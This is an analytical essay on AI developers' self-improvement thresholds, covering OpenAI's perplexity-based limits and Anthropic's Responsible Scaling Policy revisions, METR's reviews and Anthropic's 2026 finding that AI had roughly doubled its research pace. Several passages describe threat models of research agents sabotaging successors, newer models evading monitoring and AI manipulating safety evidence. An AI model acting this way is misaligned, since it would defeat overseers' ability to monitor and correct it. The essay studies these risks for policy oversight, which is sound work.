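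Outside testing is harder to arrange in this category because the debugging test uses OpenAI's confidential code and the chip test uses OpenAI's own hardware. But an outside group could easily run NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite, which need only one ordinary AI chip. An auditor could also study OpenAI's records of how its researchers use agents, which would be closer to the definition of High than any of the five tests.

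The essay also objects to the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model without them. The clause makes some sense for misuse, since refusing to answer a question achieves little if another company's model will answer it. It makes much less sense for self-improvement, because a competitor losing control of its research agents doesn't make OpenAI's agents any safer.

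The essay suggests replacing the Critical threshold with a number that an independent body would check. OpenAI would halt when a model reached a time horizon of two months on METR's measure, meaning that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two months. The author chose this length because a good researcher working without AI needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. With time horizons doubling about every 3.5 months, the author expected models to reach the threshold in roughly two years.

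A published number would be much harder to reinterpret than "several months". But the tester would need enough two-month tasks to estimate a success rate, and people to do the same tasks for comparison. Building that collection would be slow and expensive. A model that succeeded at half of the tasks might still be unable to choose good research questions. The number would work better as a trigger for an outside review than as the only condition for a halt.

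### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI's proposals on measurement began with a call for openness when it announced the intern in September. It argued that the public needed to know about specific risks, incidents and safeguards, and also to understand how the most capable systems were developing and how they were driving research.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a 22 November post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure and agree on limits based on it and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors of a model's written reasoning.

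Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so that model would score about 0.69 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The company tests its models on code from its internal codebase that it has kept out of training.

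GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for over a year. Pachocki expects further abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also warns that, as soon as 2027, AI could discover many better training methods too quickly for monitoring research to keep up.

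A shared score could fill one of the gaps in OpenAI's Critical threshold by letting developers measure progress between generations. If the score used to take a year to fall by 0.05 and then took ten weeks, they would have evidence of a fivefold speed-up. But equal drops may not represent equal progress, particularly as models approach the lowest possible score, which nobody knows. Pachocki also acknowledges that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason this way, so perplexity may not reflect much of the improvement between them, which is the company's example of a generation.

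Comparing scores across companies is harder than tracking one company's scores. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that companies train on different data and split text into tokens differently. Other developers can't check OpenAI's scores without its private code, which probably resembles OpenAI's training data more than theirs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers the companies' scores not directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. An independent body with its own secret collection of text could solve part of this problem, but the companies' training data would still differ.

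Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in a second proposal on 30 November. OpenAI now wants evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers showing that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. At the first limit, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because a company that is cautious on its own puts itself at a disadvantage, and cites its own pause in September as an example.

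Monitoring is a sensible first condition because OpenAI's tests show its newer models getting better at evading it. It would also make developers stop because of something they can't yet do, whereas the lagging indicator for Critical is met only after research has already sped up. But Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Until developers settle those points, the proposal can't stop anyone from training a more capable model, and OpenAI still decides whether its models have reached its self-improvement threshold.

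## Anthropic's AI research threshold from 2023 to mid-2026

Anthropic rewrote the AI research part of its policy five times between September 2023 and July 2026. Its models had begun to pass tests that they were supposed to fail if they were safely below the threshold, and the company no longer believed it could meet its own requirements for the most capable models. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, partly on subjective grounds, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

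### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation but none for AI research. Autonomous replication and adaptation is roughly a model's ability to keep copies of itself running and get around obstacles without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can do complex AI research independently, as it explained in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

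| Version | What a model has to be able to do | What Anthropic then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Replicate and adapt on its own | Move to ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do complex AI research independently and significantly advance AI development | Adopt stronger safeguards than ASL-2 |
| 2.1, March 2025, level AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Meet the ASL-3 Security Standard and make a written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
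| 2.1, March 2025, level AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and better methods | Meet at least an ASL-4 Security Standard, meant to stop theft by states, and probably make a written case too |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams; in practice, fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue its own goals for security, monitoring and alignment, and publish risk reports with outside review |
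| 3.1, April 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the rate of AI progress | The same as in 3.0 |

In July, Anthropic tightened the doubling test again in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic dropped the 2023 trigger because it came to think autonomy at that level didn't call for ASL-3. It kept autonomy as a checkpoint, which a model reached when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint required Anthropic to test further and speed up its work on safeguards, but not to have them in place.

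Anthropic also stopped writing specific tests into its policy. The 2023 version named placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy. Anthropic replaced them within a year and later admitted that, on one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text first. It decided that good tests change too often for its board to approve each one in advance. From then on, it had to use the best evidence available at the time to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold.

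### The two levels of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the research threshold into two widely separated levels: AI R&D-4, which concerns a single junior job, and AI R&D-5, which concerns the pace of the whole field.

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic mainly worried that a model with a researcher's access might sabotage the company. It therefore required an "affirmative case", a written account of the most immediate dangers from a model with goals of its own and how the company had dealt with them. AI R&D-4 also required ASL-3 security, but Anthropic activated that for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so from then on the affirmative case was the only new requirement that reaching the threshold would bring.

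Anthropic quantified AI R&D-5 as 1,000-fold growth in one year in the effective computing power behind the world's best model. It estimated that this power had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean an increase of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

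The number is uncertain because the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would give normal growth of about 24-fold and a threshold of about 550-fold. The threshold is also harder to reach than a simple doubling suggests. If automated research improves only the methods, and the supply of chips grows at its usual pace, the methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as normal to compensate.

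When Anthropic returned to this idea in 2026, it described the threshold as two years of progress in one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI capabilities improving twice as fast. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because the supply of chips would still limit them.

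### Why task tests stopped settling the matter

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both research levels by showing that a model had not reached the checkpoint. This shortcut made sense while models fell short of the checkpoint, because a system that can't finish an afternoon of engineering work alone can't do a researcher's job. Google used similar reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro.

Once models pass such tests, Anthropic can no longer use them as a quick way to show that a model is below the threshold, and a pass is little evidence that the model has reached it. A new researcher spends weeks on one problem, learns from colleagues which results to distrust, and has to notice when a question isn't worth the computing time. A set of eight-hour tasks measures almost none of this. Projects lasting months would measure more, but Anthropic would probably have a newer model before they were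 finished.

Anthropic had already faced this problem in biology. According to Anthropic, its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

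### Ruling out the threshold for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic decided that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Because task tests were of little use, it relied more on judgement, including staff survey responses about using the models. When it announced the Opus 4.6 decision on 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already noted this problem in both models' system cards.

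This admission is awkward because the same policy had required Anthropic to treat Opus 4 as though it had crossed the weapons threshold when the company couldn't rule that out. Anthropic concluded that it could still rule out the AI research threshold, though it disliked the kind of evidence it had to use. The policy set no limit on how subjective that evidence could be, so Anthropic also decided how much subjectivity was acceptable.

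Anthropic took some precautions in case its decision on AI R&D-4 was wrong. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report along with its decision. These reports cover much the same danger as an affirmative case. Because ASL-3 security was also in place, a mistaken decision on AI R&D-4 would probably have changed little in practice. A mistake would have been more serious at AI R&D-5, where the policy called for security that Anthropic didn't have.

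### METR's review of the February risk report

In its first risk report, published later in February, Anthropic made the broader claim that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material, and concluded in May that the evidence did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require an outside review, since none of its models had reached the new research threshold, but the company was already trying out such reviews.

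METR objected mainly to the staff survey. It said too few people took part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

A small survey can miss the employees who disagree. If a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 say no, up to 14 percent of the staff could still think it could, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Those few may be the ones who have learned to get the most out of the model, which would make their view the most informative. A larger survey would find more of them, but it would still measure only what employees believe, and they could all be wrong.

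METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a question one person left blank as a negative answer. This doesn't change the result much, but each answer matters a lot in a small survey, and the error made the evidence for low risk look slightly stronger than it was.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If agents halved the time each project takes, a team could finish twice as many projects even if no agent could replace any of its members. Employees surveyed could then truthfully answer that the model can't do a colleague's job, even though AI progress was speeding up. Even a better survey wouldn't detect this acceleration if it asked only about replacement.

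METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed given only the evidence in the original report, but by May it had more evidence. Its evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the necessary research, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. The absence of such reports is fairly good evidence about a model that anyone can buy, but weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies, which have reasons to keep their progress quiet.

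This additional evidence also came too late to guide the release, because much of it existed only after Opus 4.6 had been in use for months. Waiting turned out fine because the model fell short of the threshold, but if the model had reached it, Anthropic would have learned that from the consequences.

METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published an updated review that took the expected changes into account. It still directs readers to the original review for its assessment of the report as first submitted.

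### What version 3 replaced

Anthropic's earlier policies had a single list of safeguards for each threshold, and the company committed to having them in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic doesn't promise to do all of this alone.

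At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This would probably require security at about RAND's SL4. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, whereas Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard does not cover employees with access to the weights. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

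Anthropic's own list consists mostly of projects. The company will explore unconventional ways to protect weights from the best-resourced attackers, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and build an internal red-teaming method that outperforms its bug bounty. These projects are worthwhile, but Anthropic could complete the whole list and still have weights that a state could steal.

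A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, gives the dates and details of these projects. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. One early goal was to launch the research projects on security. On 2 April, five weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic reported that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

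The rewrite removed the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model no longer triggers requirements just because it could replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case. A new sabotage category covers part of the old concern. It applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly use this position to make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic commits to describing the abilities and tendencies of such systems in its risk reports, along with how it monitors them. This category fits the danger better than the comparison to a junior researcher did, since a model doesn't have to match one to plant a flaw in its successor's training. But Anthropic commits to less than before, because it has to describe the risk without having to show that it is acceptable.

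### The end of the commitment to pause

Before version 3, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, which meant it would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

The commitment always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how that exception grew. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the commitment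 to be unconditional.

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has to match them. If a competitor only has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but doesn't have to delay.

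If even one careless competitor is close to the frontier, neither situation holds, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. Anthropic considers this case likely and gives it as the reason for the rewrite, so the remaining duty to delay will probably lapse just when the race is most dangerous. Anthropic has since added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in version 3.4 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases beyond those it lists.

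The duty makes more sense where Anthropic is clearly ahead, because acting alone then does the most good, as with Google's highest security level.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that overall risk depends on every developer. It says that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. In 2023 it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. By 2026 it found that its evidence was too ambiguous to persuade anyone and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

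Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains it more candidly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross thresholds like AI R&D-5 within two years. He saw no way to protect model weights from state attackers by then without halting development or doing something nearly as drastic. Staff had worked urgently to meet ASL-3 because they could see how to do it, but ASL-4 was so far out of reach that they could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time.

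His best argument is that the old policy made it harder to be honest about a model's dangers. Declaring that a model had reached AI R&D-5 would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure before decisions got harder. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that a model is dangerous without having to shut down its business.

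Karnofsky also doubts that one company's pause would alert others to the danger. A developer may go through a long period when it can't show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period might appear to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors would see an opportunity. He accepts that a pause could one day be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic bound to it in advance.

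### The case against the rewrite

The critics' strongest argument is that even an imperfect promise can do some good. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, argue that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. Breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. Anthropic could also have sent a credible signal by keeping it, because a company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and keeps selling. On this argument, the new policy makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable.

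They also point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones, but now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Both rules can in theory lead to the same safeguards, but Anthropic no longer has to justify doing less, and someone else now has to give it a reason to do more.

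The threshold's history strengthens this criticism. Anthropic demoted the autonomy threshold to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed AI R&D-4 in 2026, each time removing the lowest level that carried firm duties. The second change came two weeks after Anthropic admitted that ruling out AI R&D-4 was getting harder. Opus 4.6 probably didn't prompt the rewrite, since Karnofsky says he had been working towards it for much longer. But outsiders can't draw assurance from a threshold that moves up whenever models get near it, whatever the reasons.

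Karnofsky replies that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy. He may be right about long pauses, although OpenAI stopped some work on Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Anthropic could also have made a more limited promise to hold back a model until it had finished the monitoring and logging on its own list, which it considers achievable. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to do those things.

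Karnofsky's point about pressure is a good argument for giving the decision to someone outside the company, but the rewrite does this only to a limited extent. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides whether a model has reached the research threshold. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report both covers a model past that threshold and omits important information. METR's review shows what wider use of outsiders could achieve. Anthropic no longer faced an automatic pause when it published the February report, yet it still relied on a weak survey, and METR had to point out the blank answer.

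Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They agree that Anthropic faces a real collective problem, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They value the risk reports, especially because they cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, and they note that the company didn't weaken any existing safeguard. They worry most that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the risk reports.

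That seems a fair judgement of the choice between the old promise and the new policy, but Anthropic had other options. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would have put it far behind its competitors. They add that if only collective action can keep the risk low, Anthropic should be pressing for regulation harder than it has. In April 2026 the company did give more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy. The trust can now request an external review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

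## November 2026: Anthropic determines that its AI research threshold is met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its AI research threshold. It based this determination on the models it expected to build and its overall pace of progress, not on what any existing model could do. Five days earlier, METR had published findings from an eleven-week investigation inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

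### The test in force

Anthropic had been using version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 8 July. The threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. It considers AI research easier to assess and better suited to what current models can do, and it thinks faster AI progress could quickly lead to the dangers in the other fields.

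Anthropic's threshold is met if either of two tests is met. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The doubling test is met if AI capabilities improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason.

The doubling test has two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress has to be twice as fast as both, so the test is a ratio:

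pace observed or expected ÷ the faster of the two baselines ≥ 2

Suppose Anthropic scores its models on an index where equal gains represent equal progress. It would expect to gain 10 points a year without AI, and its best sustained pace without AI was 12. To meet the test, it needs double that best pace, or 24 points a year. A gain of 21 points in a year would be more than double the expected pace but would not meet the test, because it is only 1.75 times the best pace.

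Even a gain of 24 points would fall short if nearly all of it came from Anthropic buying far more chips that year. The threshold also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to speed up progress further. Anthropic is looking for a loop in which each model helps to build a better one sooner, and one year's gain from extra chips doesn't show that.

### Why doubled productivity is not enough

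Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't meet the test, because the supply of chips still limits their experiments. Suppose that, with a fixed supply of chips, the pace of progress rises with the square root of researchers' output. Doubling their output would then make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take four times the output. The real relationship may be better or worse than a square root, but as long as chips limit research at all, doubling productivity produces less than double the progress.

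Anthropic's staff may therefore have become more than twice as productive well before the company's progress doubled. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He found that if the code was as good and concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree.

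Claims about productivity also need a precise meaning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one natural reading of a fourfold gain, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them in exchange for technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the usual time may truthfully report a fourfold gain on that task, even if the rest of the job takes as long as before.

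### The August risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed its models as of 15 July. Benzinga (2026) reported that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The company believed that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident about this than before, because its most concrete task tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

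Anthropic also discussed an earlier speed-up, in 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company was fairly confident this speed-up had come from causes other than AI, but thought its models had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. In the doubling test, a fast period without much help from AI raises the baseline that later progress must double.

The private version of the report was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

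METR read both versions and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Using the private report's figures for one leading indicator, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

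METR was right to suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate about Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell whether that estimate was 1.2, which would have left the company plenty of time, or 1.97, which was too close to the threshold for anyone to know whether the threshold had been met.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

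METR conducted its larger investigation from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, shared the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

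METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR measured capabilities with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

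Based on all its evidence, METR also made the broader judgement that the pace was close to double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Published estimates had been rising quickly. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to the figures in two earlier Anthropic system cards:

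| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 | Leading indicators up to 15 July |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 | One leading indicator |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Not specified by thezvi |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Benchmark trend without the newest internal models |
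| METR's assessment, benchmark index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark trend including unreleased models |
| METR's assessment, overall | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | All the evidence METR saw |

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models that Anthropic had not released. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. They make it much harder to believe that the Mythos generation brought a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. An outsider who looked only at released models could still argue this.

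METR thinks the index could exaggerate the improvement for two reasons. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster by comparison. But METR also thinks progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks.

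### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but considers that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. People still run the research and use the models mainly as assistants. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

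If the pace rose from 10 index points a year to 19, an 80 percent share would mean that AI accounted for about 7 of the extra 9 points and other causes for about 2. That easily satisfies the doubling test's requirement that AI should plausibly be a large part of the reason for the increase. But it also implies that Anthropic would now gain about 12 points a year without AI, and 19 is only 1.6 times 12, which complicates another part of the test.

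METR's factor of 1.9 compares the present with the past, whereas Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with a present in which AI contributes little. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, a simple calculation reduces even the top of METR's interval, 2.8, to about 2.1. The result depends heavily on that percentage. If AI caused all of the acceleration, the ratio would be 1.9. METR's finding of "roughly double" therefore isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic had already passed its own test by October. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the assessment alongside the policy and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, according to thezvi.

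Employees' estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

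Productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress, as the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows. If the twelvefold gain, which is about three and a half doublings, were real and had produced the whole acceleration, each doubling of productivity would have made progress only about 20 percent faster. Staff had probably overestimated their gains, but even a much smaller true figure would leave a large gap.

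METR also looked for obstacles that might soon slow progress, such as a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that conclusion.

thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. That is possible, but it is a lot to draw from one year of data with such a wide interval. Most of the measured speed-up came from people working with AI assistants, and METR's data can't yet show how fast research would go without them.

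### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

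Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

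This is a good reason to withhold training methods but a weaker one to withhold a bare forecast of the rate of progress, since a competitor who learned that Anthropic expected to reach a factor of 2.3 by next summer still wouldn't know how to get there. Outside access was useful despite the redactions, because METR's report gave the public its only independent estimate that included the unreleased models.

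### The determination

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its business and the risks to it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. Zinner compared it with the two amendments that followed:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred".
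- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold.
- On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

The day before the second amendment, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In it, the company wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

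The card and the filing are compatible because the doubling test includes the words "observe or expect", so Anthropic can meet the threshold by forecasting a doubled pace before it measures one. In the filing, Anthropic said its determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The doubling test is also a poor fit for judging models one at a time, because pace can only be measured across a series of models. Suppose Anthropic's models are gaining 19 index points a year against a baseline of 10, and the company forecasts a gain of 23 points a year over the next three generations. None of its current models can replace its staff, and the measured pace hasn't quite doubled, but the company can declare the threshold met because it expects the pace to double.

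The forecast makes the determination hard to assess because Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it to happen. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and what the determination meant, and that further reports would follow.

The filing was an odd place to announce a result under a safety policy. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law gives a company strong reasons to disclose risks to investors, so the share sale may have led Anthropic to disclose the determination earlier than the policy alone would have. But the public learned of it from a paragraph about business risks, without the reasoning that a risk report should contain.

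### What the threshold required and what Anthropic chose

Meeting the threshold obliged Anthropic to pursue the projects on its own list, but not to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic also took two steps that the policy does not list at this threshold. It introduced a six-week delay to pre-training (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text) and a 14-day limit on using new models for capabilities research (work to make models more capable).

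| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research on protecting weights; central logs of all critical AI development; systematic alignment assessments; stronger internal red-teaming | Anthropic's own plan at the threshold |
| Risk reports on the progress of that work, with outside review | Anthropic's own plan; a firm minimum applies in some cases |
| Security at about RAND's SL4; controls on insiders up to the chief executive; a strong case that the models have no dangerous goals | Recommended for the industry, with no promise to act alone |
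| Six-week delay to pre-training | Anthropic's choice |
| 14-day limit on using new models for capabilities research | Anthropic's choice |

The two voluntary steps address the acceleration more directly than most of the required ones. Logs can help staff notice a research agent that misbehaves, but they don't slow research down. A limit on using new models for research directly restricts the process in which each model helps to build the next. The delay to pre-training may do less than it appears to, because a company working at double its old pace makes in three weeks the progress that used to take six, and researchers may still be able to improve models in other ways.

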